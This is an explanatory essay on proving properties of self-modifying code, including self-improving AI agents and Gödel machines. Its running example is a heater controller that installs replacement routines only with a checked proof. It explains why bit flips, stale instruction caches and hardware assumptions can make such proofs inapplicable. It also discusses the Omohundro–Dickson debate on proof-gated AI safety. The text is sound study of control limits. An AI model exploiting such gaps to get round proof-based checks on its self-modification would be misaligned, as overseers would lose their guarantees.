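# Formal guarantees about self-modifying AI code on hardware that can fail

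## Program proofs, self-modifying code and hardware faults: the basic ideas

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program has a stated property, such as never writing outside its own memory or never returning a number above some limit. A proof covers every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, so proofs are attractive for code that changes itself. If an AI system changed its own program only after proving that each change preserved some safety property, it could in principle rewrite itself indefinitely without losing that property.

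A proof about a program is a proof about a mathematical model of a computer, but the physical computer in the data centre sometimes computes wrongly. Knowing what a program proof consists of helps to show what the proof can guarantee on such a machine.

### What goes into a program proof

The usual notation comes from Tony Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, where P{Q}R means that if P is true before program Q starts, then R is true once Q has finished. Together, P and R form a specification, an exact statement of what a program must or must not do.

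Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. As long as y is no bigger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The specification is that at the end x = r + y × q, with r smaller than y.

Nobody can run this program for every x and y, so the proof uses an invariant, a statement about the machine's state that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is x = r + y × q. It holds at the start because r is x and q is 0. Each pass through the loop lowers r by y and raises y × q by the same amount, so the sum doesn't change. The loop stops only when r is less than y, which is the other half of the specification. With x = 17 and y = 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while q goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, and r + 5q is 17 every time. The formal proof takes twelve lines,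 which Hoare called "excessively tedious", and covers all non-negative integers.

The proof also doesn't show that the program finishes. If y is 0, the loop never ends, but the program still meets its specification because P{Q}R only concerns what is true after Q finishes. A proof establishes only the specification as written, so it doesn't cover requirements that the specification's author left out.

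A program proof also needs a machine model, a mathematical description of the computer that the proof reasons about. This usually amounts to the meaning of each instruction. For example, suppose a computer can represent only 0, 1, 2 and 3. Adding 1 to 3 might halt the program, give 3 again as the largest number available, or wrap round to 0. Hoare wrote a separate axiom for each convention and warned that a property deduced from one of them need not hold on a machine that follows another.

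The model of a real processor is longer but no harder to understand. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) models part of the instruction set of the DEC Alpha processor. A state of the abstract machine consists of the contents of the registers and memory, plus a program counter that marks the current instruction. The add instruction adds a register and an operand modulo 2^64, puts the sum in another register and advances the program counter by one. The paper leaves out the pipeline, the cache, timing and interrupts, on the grounds that a complete description would be extremely complex and hard to trust. The model also has no rule for an addition that gives the wrong result. Anyone who uses such a proof on a real chip therefore relies on a hardware assumption, the premise that the physical computer behaves as the machine model says. There is some dispute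 about what exactly that premise contains.

The last idea is the proof checker, a program that tests whether a purported proof follows the rules of the logic. Finding a proof can take years of ingenuity, but checking a fully formal one is routine, because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a permitted rule. Hales (2014), in *Developments in Formal Proofs*, describes HOL Light, software for writing and checking proofs in which every theorem has to pass through a core of about 400 lines of code. A proof's source therefore doesn't matter, because the checker applies the same rules whether a mathematician, a language model or an attacker wrote it. The checker itself belongs to the trusted base, which is everything the proof does not cover that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

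### Code that changes code

In nearly all modern computers, instructions and data share one memory. John von Neumann and colleagues proposed this design in 1945 for a machine called EDVAC. According to the University of Vermont's *Stored program paradigm* (2025), programs are "simply data in memory", so other programs can modify or even generate them.

On x86, the instruction set of most personal computers, the byte B8 followed by a four-byte number is an instruction to load that number into a register called eax. *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86* (Myreen, 2010) lists this encoding. Programmers write bytes in base sixteen, two digits to a byte. The number 100 is 64 in base sixteen, so "load 100" is B8 64 00 00 00. The 64 is an ordinary byte in memory. A program with permission to write there can change what it will do next by replacing the 64 with 65, which turns the instruction into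 "load 101".

Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007), in *Certified self-modifying code*, use "self-modifying code" for any program that loads, generates or mutates code while running. Such programs are common. When a computer starts, a boot loader fetches the operating system into memory and hands control to it. Fast implementations of languages such as Java rely on just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine instructions during the run, write those instructions to memory as data, and then jump to them. Myreen's compiler, a small one built for the sake of the proof, turns the eleven-character greatest common divisor program `=6<4-j0sj0.` into 32 bytes of x86 code. Software updates also modify code, though more slowly than hot patchers, which alter a program without stopping it. Buzzetti (2026), in *Smocq*, points out that hot patchers do security-critical work but that there are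 still few ways to prove them sound.

AI agents that edit their own code are a newer case. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that modifies its own code repository. It keeps a new version if that version compiles and can still edit code, and scores it on programming benchmarks. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the agent's score on a set of real software-repair tasks rose from 20% to 50% over one run. The underlying language model stayed frozen while the agent rewrote the program around it. Other agents make changes during a task. For example, the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rebuilds its own tools while working on a software problem.

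The name "Gödel machine" comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's stricter 2003 proposal. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), a Gödel machine may change any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin version replaces the proof with benchmark tests.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own methods and tools for proving mathematical theorems. A fixed copy of the proof checker Lean, which the agent cannot change, decides which theorems count as proved. The agent's success rate on 244 held-out problems rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. Lean checks the agent's proofs of theorems but not its new code, which only has to run and pass some basic tests. So none of these working agents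 performs a proof-gated rewrite, a change to a program's own code that takes effect only after a checker has accepted a proof about the new code.

### Hardware faults

A hardware fault is a physical flaw or malfunction in a computer. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard division of faults into transient and permanent. A transient fault is a passing physical error that leaves the device undamaged. For example, a neutron from cosmic rays can pass through a chip and free charge that flips a stored bit from 0 to 1. A permanent fault is a defect, such as a manufacturing flaw or a worn-out part, that stays in the device and can repeat the same error. Although the defect is permanent, the wrong results may come and go with the workload, temperature or voltage, as *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes.

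Silent data corruption is a wrong result that no hardware or software check reports. Google's *Silent Data Corruption* help page gives the example of a processor that computes 1 + 1 as 3, possibly with no sign of an error.

Many faults do no harm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between a fault (the cause), an error (the wrong state inside the machine) and a failure (wrong behaviour that a user could see). A defective circuit causes no error if no program uses it, and when a program multiplies a corrupted number by zero, the error does not lead to a failure.

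### An updater that demands a proof

A heater controller whose power setting must never go above 100 shows how these ideas fit together. Other software requests a setting x, and the controller passes x through a routine that returns min(x, 100), the smaller of x and 100. From time to time someone, perhaps an AI agent looking for faster code, offers a replacement routine. The controller's updater accepts it only with a checked proof that its output never exceeds 100.

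The design follows the scheme that Necula and Lee called proof-carrying code. In their system, untrusted users could load small programs for sorting network traffic into the operating-system kernel, provided that each program came with a proof that it was safe. The kernel checked each proof once, which took between 1 and 3 milliseconds, and then ran the program at full speed.

Suppose the candidate is this, with c a spare register:

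```
1   c := 100
2   if x ≤ c, go to line 4
3   x := c
4   return x
```

The updater first reads the candidate's bytes and the accompanying proof into a spare area of memory. None of the new code runs yet.

Then it checks the proof. For this it has to work out, from the bytes themselves, what the proof needs to establish, and following Necula and Lee it does so backwards from the end. At line 4 the requirement is x ≤ 100. Line 3 copies c into x, so just before line 3 the requirement is c ≤ 100. Line 2 can go either way, so before it two things must hold: if x ≤ c then x ≤ 100, and if x > c then c ≤ 100. Line 1 sets c to 100. Putting 100 in place of c gives the condition for the whole routine:

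(x ≤ 100 ⇒ x ≤ 100) and (x > 100 ⇒ 100 ≤ 100)

Both halves are true for every x, and the very short proof passes. If line 1 had been c := 228, the first half would have been x ≤ 228 ⇒ x ≤ 100. That is false when x is 101, so no valid proof could exist and the updater would have rejected the candidate.

Next, the updater copies the code from the spare area to the address of the controller's limiting routine, overwriting the old one. When the next request arrives, the processor jumps to that address and executes whatever bytes are there. Nothing checks the proof again. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula counted this as a main advantage of the method, because one check suffices however many times the program runs.

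This works indefinitely on a perfect machine with a bug-free updater. "The routine at this address never returns more than 100" is an invariant of the controller. It holds for the original routine and every accepted replacement preserves it, so it still holds after a billion replacements, by the same reasoning that showed that r + 5q stays at 17. Hoare had already remarked that it is always valid to replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. The criterion here is loose, since a routine that returned 0 for every request would also satisfy it but leave the house cold.

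### A correct proof and a proof that applies

The installed routine stores the number 100 as the byte 01100100, which is 64 + 32 + 4. The leftmost bit is worth 128, so if it flips, the byte becomes 11100100, which is 228.

A flipped bit does not invalidate the proof. The full theorem is that if memory keeps what the updater wrote there, and every instruction does what the machine model describes, then the routine never returns more than 100. The flipped bit makes the "if" part false for this particular controller, but the theorem is still true. Similarly, Euclid's theorem about the angles of a triangle is still true when a surveyor measures a very large triangle on the ground and gets more than 180 degrees, because the theorem applies to triangles on a plane and the earth's surface is curved.

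In *LAPSE*, a 2026 paper on proofs for machine code, Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues rightly say that a fault can leave a proved result "inapplicable". Hales likewise writes that proofs in general concern "idealized descriptions of things rather than the physical objects themselves".

The updater's proof can be correct while the heater receives 228, so proving the same theorem more carefully gives no protection against this error. The checker runs on the same controller, so its result also reaches the updater as a stored bit, which a hardware fault could flip.

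Hoare expected that once the program, its compiler and the design of the hardware had all been proved correct, confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". That limit may hardly matter for a program that runs once, but its effect is less obvious for a program that has replaced its own code a million times, relying on the same electronics each time.

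## What a proof assumes about the machine that runs the program

The theorem about the heater routine has the form

(H and A) ⇒ P

where P is the property that the routine never returns more than 100, H is the hardware assumption, and A collects the other premises, for example that no other device writes to the routine's part of memory. The proof establishes only the arrow, and if H or A is false of a particular controller, P may or may not hold.

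Verifiers write these premises down, but other people tend to omit them when describing the result. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn (1989) describes her work on Viper, a British microprocessor meant for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. She notes that the assumptions in a formal theorem appear explicitly on the left of the implication. Viper's promotional material advertised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification, but as far as Cohn knew, nobody had done any formal proof at or near the level of the chip's logic gates.

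The conditional form also puts a limit on the risk. If the arrow holds, P can fail only when H or A fails, so

Pr(P fails) ≤ Pr(H fails) + Pr(A fails)

Suppose that on any given day the hardware malfunctions with probability one in a million, and some other device overwrites the routine with probability one in a thousand. The heater then exceeds its limit with probability at most 0.001001, and a perfect processor would lower that bound only to 0.001. The proof establishes the inequality, but the two input probabilities have to come from measurement.

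The contents of H depend on who writes it. *What the Proofs Assume*, the published list of assumptions for the verified operating-system kernel seL4, requires that nobody has tampered with the hardware, that it works as the formal model predicts and that it runs within its operating conditions. The heater routine needs much less. A chip with a broken multiplier violates that version of H, but the routine's four lines never multiply anything. A theorem could apply to more machines by assuming only that the instructions and bytes the routine uses work correctly. The guarantee would still require those parts to work every time, from when the updater checks the proof until the routine's last use.

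### From the specification down to the device

The specification, the logic, the proof checker, the compiler, the instruction set, the circuit design and the physical device all lie between what the householder wants and the current in the heater, and each can go wrong separately.

A specification can fail to express what its author wanted. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, imagines a program meant to factor a number C, with the specification A × B = C. Its author proves it correct, runs it on 14 and gets 1 and 14. The author adds the condition that neither factor may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Both versions meet their specifications. No proof could have exposed the mistake, because neither specification included the author's wish for 2 and 7.

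The logic is better supported. Hales sketches a consistency proof for higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light. The proof interprets statements as claims about sets, then shows that under this interpretation the three axioms are true and each of the ten rules of inference leads from true statements only to true ones. Truth is therefore an invariant of the system, just as x = r + y × q was an invariant of Hoare's division program, so no derivation can end in a falsehood. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. Because of Gödel's theorem, nobody expects higher-order logic to prove its own consistency without an extra axiom, so some assumption must always be taken on trust.

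Researchers have verified the core of the HOL Light proof checker with HOL Light itself, strengthened by one such axiom. They then translated that proof automatically into two other proof systems and checked it again there. Hales also describes how later work on CakeML, a programming language with an exact mathematical definition, closed some remaining gaps. One gap was that the language in which HOL Light runs had strings that a program could alter, so someone could edit a proved theorem to state something else.

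Verifying the verifier seems to start an infinite regress. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy (1989) gives the practical answer that the checker is one program with many users, so it may deserve a great deal of human scrutiny, and that its bugs are unlikely to be exactly the ones that would make it wrongly approve itself.

A compiler can introduce errors into a program whose source code is correct. Verified compilers exist, such as CompCert for the language C, but their proofs also have limits. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, mentions a study of C compilers that found bugs in the unverified parts of CompCert. Paulson takes this as a sign that people don't find bugs in verified code. One study can't establish that in general, but we would expect this pattern if a proof's conclusion follows from its premises and the premises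 are the weak point. The heater's updater avoids the problem by deriving its proof condition from the candidate's bytes, so the compiler is not part of the trusted base.

Proofs can continue below the compiler into the hardware design, as they did for Viper. Its top-level specification described how each type of instruction changes the memory and the visible registers. The next level down was a model that broke each instruction into a sequence of events. Below that was a "block model" with units such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and the gate-level design was lower again.

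Cohn proved that the event model implements the top-level specification. Both levels represented the arithmetic unit by the same expression, which the proof never had to evaluate, so the proof would not have caught a mistake in the definition of addition. For the block model, she worked out the effect of every instruction, assuming that nobody resets the chip halfway through one, but she had not finished comparing the results with the top level. Her first formal version of the block diagram had two line names swapped. She derived plausible results from it and found the error later, through an unsystematic inspection.

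Cohn also found minor errors in the top-level specification and the event model, none of which was evident in the manufactured chips. Verifying a model can therefore reveal faults that the device doesn't have and miss faults that it does.

Verifiers could go further down, to transistors and electrical effects. Each step replaces one hardware assumption with another about a lower level, by proving that the lower one implies the higher one. The chain H₃ ⇒ H₂ ⇒ H₁ can grow indefinitely, but its leftmost assumption always remains unproved, because a proof relates one description to another and a piece of silicon is not a description. People can only observe and measure the silicon, as Cohn says, and a chip may wear out after passing every test.

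Hales makes the same concession for formal mathematics: "Without exception, all physical devices are prone to failure." He cites soft errors, transient faults typically caused by alpha particles interacting with memory. They occur steadily, at a rate that depends on factors such as the hardware's architecture and height above sea level. He still considers formal mathematics orders of magnitude more reliable than ordinary refereed papers, and that seems right, since anyone who doubts a theorem can run the checker again on a different computer. But rerunning a control program can't undo the effects of sending 228 to a heater last night.

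### The assumptions of seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls their access to memory and devices. Its proof covers the C code and, on some processors, the binary code as well. The developers publish what the proof leaves to trust:

| Assumption | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines of ARM assembly, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
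| Hardware | The machine works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions and without tampering |
| Hardware management | The kernel handles caches and the address-translation buffer correctly, and they don't affect its behaviour |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel correctly and put it into a consistent initial state |
| Virtual memory | The developers found all the conditions under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally |
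| Direct memory access | Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly |
| Side channels (for confidentiality only) | The hardware model contains every route by which information can leak, which the developers know to be false |

The proof also assumes that higher-order logic is consistent and that the proof checker checked this proof correctly. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the table instead. They also say that if a cosmic ray changes memory, seL4's correctness predictions "do not apply", and that traditional testing doesn't help in that case either.

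It is hard to leave out an assumption about the C code. *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the seL4 forum, explains that the prover reads in all the kernel's entry points, and the proof fails unless every function they call has either a proof or an explicit assumption. Assumptions about the hardware have no such safeguard. The developers had to work out the virtual-memory conditions themselves, and they warn that the machine-checked proof doesn't force them to find every one. A prover will also accept a machine model that leaves out cosmic rays.

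The list of assumptions has become shorter over time. An earlier article, *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, also assumed a correct compiler, but automatic tools can now check the compiled code against the C code on supported processors. The developers write that in theory all the listed assumptions could be removed, and other groups have already verified assembly code and low-level hardware management. For hardware, removing an assumption can only mean replacing it with a lower-level one, since the developers also accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

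The boot-code assumption matters more for a program that rewrites itself than for an ordinary kernel. seL4's proof assumes the kernel has been loaded into memory correctly, which happens once per boot. A self-modifying program loads new code with every rewrite, so it relies on a similar assumption each time.

The seL4 team still tests its verified kernel. When Paulson asked Gerwin Klein, a member of the team, what was left to test, Klein's answer included code that the proof assumes is correct, unverified configurations, timing, and whether the interface is what its designers intended.

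### Can a proof guarantee anything about a physical machine?

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Smith used this case to argue that a proof of correctness would not have helped, because the designers' model of the world did not include the moon. In his account, a model stands between the program and the world. Proofs concern how the program relates to the model, and nobody has a theory of how the model relates to the world. Simulations have the same limit because they also run on the model. Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

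Smith also mentions a false alert in another American warning system, where a faulty chip put random digits into the count of Soviet missiles. Designers can permanently fix the earlier error by adding the moon to their model. The chip, however, was not working as designed, so a more accurate model of its design would not have prevented the false alert. Designers could model the chip as sometimes producing random digits, but the model would then predict a range of outcomes instead of one. Verifiers can prove things about machine models that include faults, but only for the faults they put in.

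The philosopher James Fetzer drew a harsher conclusion. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, held that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". William Bevier and two colleagues reduced his argument to three claims, and Fetzer called the summary reasonable as long as the first claim described the verifiers' view. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, lists them:

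1. Program verification aims at a mathematical method for guaranteeing the performance of a program.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for an algorithm, which a machine cannot execute, but impossible for a program, which a machine can.
3. Fruitless efforts to guarantee reliability gain little and may lose much.

Fetzer based the second claim on the premise that a computer is a complex causal system. People learn what such systems do from experience, which never gives the certainty of a mathematical proof.

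In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's claim about the aim of verification a straw man and complained that he had cited nobody who promised an absolute guarantee about running hardware. Fetzer answered that he was attacking Hoare, who had written in his 1969 paper that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Barwise had left the words "in any given environment" out of Hoare's sentence when he quoted it. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them, so the missing words don't settle what Hoare meant.

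Hoare's remark in the same paper about the reliability of the electronics is clearer evidence that he treated the hardware as a limit on the guarantee. The ten therefore have the stronger case about Hoare, but Viper's advertisements show that some people did make the claim Fetzer was attacking.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a short refutation of the view that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is logically equivalent to "true", a one-step proof shows that the program meets it. This is valid, but it only applies to specifications that rule nothing out. For example, if a specification allows a heater routine to return any number, or none, the routine meets it even if the chip burns out.

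Bevier and his colleagues answered the claim about physical machines by arguing that the gap between a physical logic gate and its Boolean function is too small to matter, and that denying any relation between the two would make physical science impossible. Barwise thought Fetzer was right to separate the model from the machine, and that his opponents sometimes confused them. But every use of mathematics has this gap. Theorems about a model apply to the world to the extent that the model fits it, and the evidence for the fit is usually empirical. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, since people build computers and understand them fairly well.

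Barwise's defence has a weak point with hardware faults, because a small fault can have a large effect. He says that if the world is "continuous enough" and the axioms are nearly true, the conclusions will be nearly true as well. That works for a beam, which will carry roughly 1% less if its steel is 1% weaker than the engineer assumed. But in the heater controller, one wrong bit turns 100 into 228. Paulson makes a similar point about testing when he compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. A machine model can be exactly right almost all the time and still have serious consequences when it is wrong. The value of a proof then depends on how often the model is wrong, and neither Fetzer's argument nor Barwise's includes that number.

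Fetzer's view on whether verification is worth the effort was milder than his article suggested. In a 1990 online post, *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, he denied that proofs can absolutely guarantee performance, but accepted that they provide inconclusive evidence and should be one method among several. Charlie Martin, who had been arguing with him, found almost nothing to disagree with.

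Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois replied with an example much like the heater. If a radiation machine must never emit more than X units of power, he would put the check power < X in the one subroutine that turns the power on. The patient could still come to harm if the computer's less-than operation broke, but Johnson thought that much less likely than a mistake by the operator. McCarthy also said we would be a lot better off if programs usually failed because of machine error. These are good reasons to verify software, but they depend on machine errors being rare compared with other errors, and that comparison changes once proofs have removed most of the software errors.

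Fetzer also discussed self-modifying code, using the example of cruise missiles that could reprogram themselves on the way to their targets. He wrote that the only way to verify such programs would be to establish their correctness as the missile constructed them, and he implied that this was impractical by inviting the ten letter-writers to ride along and try. Seven years later, Necula and Lee's kernel was checking proofs about newly arrived code, which weakens the practical objection. His point about causal systems still applies to the missile's processor.

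### The same dispute about AI

People had the same argument in 2024, this time about AI safety. Steve Omohundro, who had developed the idea with the physicist Max Tegmark, wants infrastructure to refuse any request from an AI system unless the AI supplies a proof that it obeys the rules people have set. Andrew Dickson objected that strong guarantees about the behaviour of AI systems in the physical world are unattainable. He thought that people could, at best, get guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.

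In 1989, McCarthy distinguished specifications of a program's inputs and outputs from specifications of its effects in the world. For a program that directs aircraft to land, the first kind can require that it clear a plane to land only after the previous one has left the runway. The second can require that the planes land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and obedient pilots. Proving that the planes land safely requires a mathematical theory of all these things. Dickson doubted that such theories would be good enough.

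Omohundro replied that physics already has a complete theory of everything that happens at everyday energies, and that proofs don't require anyone to simulate the world in detail. His example was a weight on a spring, which obeys ma = −kx, where m is the mass, a the acceleration, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from rest. If v is the speed, the total energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The energy's rate of change is mva + kxv = v(ma + kx), which is zero because ma = −kx. The energy is therefore constant, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its rest position. This is an invariant of the same kind as Hoare's, and it shows that a guarantee about a physical model can be exact and permanent. But the guarantee assumes that no other force acts on the weight. One knock can add energy and carry the weight past the limit, much as one stray particle can carry the heater past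 100.

Omohundro's other main example was bridges. Engineers have precise rules for building them, and many bridges have stood for hundreds of years. A proof checker could certify that an AI system's bridge design follows the rules. The certificate would cover only the design, though. Confidence that bridges built to those rules stay up comes from tests of materials and long experience. Omohundro largely accepts this, since he says that engineers need to know where their models are valid and that infrastructure should detect attempts to push it outside those limits. He is right that conditional guarantees can justify great confidence for a long time, but the proof alone doesn't supply that confidence, as Dickson points out. Unlike a bridge, a stored bit has no safety margin unless somebody adds spare copies or check bits.

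Better physical models could still make the hardware assumption safer. In the Rowhammer effect, a program flips bits in some rows of a memory chip by accessing neighbouring rows in certain patterns, and denser chips are more vulnerable. A formal model that included the chip's electromagnetic behaviour might let verifiers prove that a given program never produces a dangerous pattern. No such model could predict when the next cosmic-ray neutron will hit a particular memory cell, because physics can give only the rate of such hits.

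## How code that rewrites itself is proved correct on a perfect machine

Even on a computer that never makes an error, most program logics can't handle code that changes itself. In Hoare's notation P{Q}R, Q stands for one particular program, and the proof rules rely on it staying the same while it runs.

A loop of three instructions is enough to break them:

```
A:  load 100 into eax          (bytes B8 64 00 00 00)
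    add 1 to the byte at A+1
    jump to A
```

The byte at address A+1 is the 64 inside the first instruction, so the first pass loads 100, the second loads 101 and the third loads 102. Someone applying Hoare's rules in the usual way would look at each instruction once and conclude from the first that eax is 100 whenever that instruction has just run. The second instruction writes to memory, but in this kind of logic the program isn't in memory, so the write can't affect that conclusion. Each step follows the rules, but the conclusion is false from the second pass on.

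### Code as part of the state

Cai, Shao and Vaynberg's 2007 framework for certified self-modifying code drops the assumption that code is fixed. It treats the program's bytes as part of the machine's state, so an invariant can describe them like any other data. Let k be the number of completed passes through the loop. The invariant is that whenever execution reaches A, the bytes there are B8, then 100 + k, then three zeros (100 + k wraps round to 0 after 255, the largest number a byte can hold). The load puts 100 + k into eax, the addition raises the byte by 1, and the jump returns to A with one more pass completed, so the invariant holds again.

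Treating code as data creates extra work, because any write to memory might change the program. Separation logic keeps this work manageable. Its main connective is ∗, and P ∗ R means that the state splits into two non-overlapping parts, with P true of one and R true of the other. If code turns P into Q without touching anything else, it also turns P ∗ R into Q ∗ R, whatever R is. Suppose R is "the limiting routine is intact" and P ∗ R holds before the heater's display is updated. The existing proof about the display code then also shows that the routine stays intact, and nobody has to recheck that code's writes.

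One address can also hold different code at different times. As Myreen describes the framework, blocks of code may overlap, appear and disappear, but when execution starts at an address, one of the blocks allowed there must be in memory. The three authors used the method on many small programs, including some that generate code as they run, for two types of processor.

Buzzetti presents Smocq as the first machine-checked method for proving arbitrary properties of real code that changes parts of its own instructions, as the loop does. Buzzetti has verified a toy program in detail and sketched how to verify a realistic hot patcher, but has not yet shown that the method works for large programs.

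### Stale instructions and just-in-time compilers

If the machine model used in a proof leaves something out, a program proved correct can still run the wrong code on a processor that isn't malfunctioning. For example, processors keep copies of recent instructions in a small, fast memory called an instruction cache. Writing new instructions to main memory doesn't necessarily update those copies, so the processor may still run the old instructions.

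Suppose that the heater's old routine keeps its limit in register c, and the replacement does the same job with register d:

```
     old routine                    new routine
1    c := 100                       d := 100
2    if x ≤ c, go to line 4         if x ≤ d, go to line 4
3    x := c                         x := d
4    return x                       return x
```

Both routines have valid proofs, but neither proof covers a mixture of the two. If the cache still holds the old line 1 while the other lines come from memory, the processor sets c to 100 and then compares x with whatever an earlier program left in d. If d holds 228, a request for 250 returns 228.

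Cai and colleagues' framework leaves out the instruction cache, but Myreen included it in the machine model for his compiler. In this model, the processor fetches an instruction from the cache if the cache holds a copy, but programs read and write data only in main memory. Before each instruction, the cache may load any set of bytes from memory and discard any others. Real caches update in more limited ways, so a proof that covers every possible update also covers theirs.

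Myreen's model defines code as "safe-to-execute" data, meaning that the right bytes are in memory and the cache has no outdated copy of them. Newly written bytes count only as data until the program makes a particular kind of jump, which the model assumes clears the cache on x86 processors. The x86 instruction set has no instruction just for clearing the instruction cache, and Myreen found Intel's advice on self-modifying code ambiguous, so he assumed as little as he could by giving only one type of jump this effect.

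Myreen verified two compilers, one that generates all its machine code before running any of it and one that translates each piece of the input program only when execution first reaches it. In the second, each branch in the generated code starts as a call to the code generator, with the number of the instruction to run next. The generator translates that instruction and its neighbours if it hasn't already, then overwrites the call with a direct jump to the translated code, so the program skips the generator the next time it takes that branch.

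The final machine code depends on which branches the program took and in which order, so there can be a huge number of versions. The proof covers them all with an invariant that allows each branch to be either a call to the generator or a jump to the correct translation, whose address is recorded in a table. Every overwrite replaces such a call with such a jump, so it preserves the invariant. Myreen's theorem also guarantees that the compiled program finishes whenever the original program would. Cai and colleagues' framework doesn't guarantee this.

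The second compiler took 2,550 lines of proof script and automation, compared with 1,231 for the first. That is a modest amount of proof work for covering so many versions of the code, but it was possible because Myreen knew in advance every kind of change the generator could make. An AI system looking for better code will produce changes that nobody has listed, so its updater needs a general test, such as a proof checker.

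### A prover that replaces its own checker

The heater's updater keeps the same proof checker forever. Milawa, a program for proving theorems, can replace its checker as well.

Myreen and Davis, in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, explain how this works. Milawa starts with a checker that accepts only the most basic steps of its logic, which has 13 rules of inference and 56 axioms. Proofs made of such small steps become very long, so a user can submit a new checker that accepts larger ones. Before Milawa installs it, the current checker has to accept a proof of this statement:

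*For every formula φ, if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then the initial checker could have proved φ.*

The Milawa theorem prover replaces its own proof checker several times as it starts up, and it must justify each replacement with a proof that the current checker accepts. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, number the resulting provers from Level 2 to Level 11. Level 2 adds rules for propositional logic. By Level 10, Milawa can use rules that apply only under certain conditions to simplify a complicated expression in a single proof step.

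The argument for trusting the final checker relies on another invariant, that the current checker accepts only what the initial checker could have proved. This is true at the start. Suppose it is true of the current checker, and that checker accepts the statement about its replacement. Then the initial checker could have proved that statement too. If everything the initial checker can prove is true, the statement is true, and the invariant holds for the new checker. On a perfect machine, the invariant therefore holds after any number of replacements, as with the heater's routines.

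The argument depends on the initial checker proving only true statements. To establish this, Myreen and Davis used a separate theorem prover called HOL4, which has a stronger logic. They proved three things:

1. Milawa's rules of inference lead only to true conclusions.
2. The source code of Milawa's kernel, about 2,000 lines of the language Lisp, follows those rules.
3. The machine code that runs the Lisp program executes it correctly.

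The first part has to cover new definitions as well as rules, because each replacement checker is a function that a user has defined in Milawa's logic. A bad definition can introduce a contradiction, which would make every statement provable. For example, if Milawa accepted a function with f(x) = 1 + f(x), then f(0) would equal 1 + f(0), but Milawa can prove that no a equals 1 + a. Milawa therefore requires a proof that each new recursive function always finishes, which this one doesn't. Myreen and Davis proved that this requirement is enough to prevent such contradictions.

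Davis and Myreen's combined theorem is that Milawa, running on their verified Lisp system, prints only true theorems. They found mistakes in Milawa's code, but none that would have let it prove a falsehood. Beneath Milawa are 8,200 lines of verified machine code. An unverified C program of about 200 lines allocates memory and starts this code. Davis and Myreen set aside whether the physical machine properly implements its instruction set, which they call the "inexact question".

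Milawa shows that a program can repeatedly replace the part of itself that checks replacements without losing its original guarantee. The guarantee is only that each new checker is sound, not that it is useful for achieving any goal.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine has to prove that a change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer whose initial program, p, has two parts. One interacts with the outside world, and the other searches for proofs about how to improve p.

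The search starts from six kinds of axioms. Here is what they might contain if the machine controlled the heater:

| Axioms | What they describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the machine's state changes from one step to the next | The program counter goes up by 1 unless there is a jump |
| Reward | The value of events and the costs of computing and acting | Each setting above 100 costs a million points |
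| Environment | How the surroundings may respond to outputs | More power makes the room warmer |
| Uncertainty and string manipulation | Ordinary arithmetic, probability and facts about strings of bits | The probability of a request in the next minute |
| Initial state | What is in memory at the start | The bytes of p |
| Utility | The overall goal | Expected total reward over the rest of the controller's life |

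Schmidhuber's example of a hardware axiom is that if a 64-bit counter contains n at time t, it contains n + 1 at time t + 1, provided that there is no jump and n is not too large. The axiom has no exception for a counter that skips a number, so it assumes that the hardware works correctly. People make the same assumption when they rely on a proof about the heater's updater, but a Gödel machine uses it as a premise every time it reasons about its own future.

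The utility is usually the expected total of future rewards:

u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

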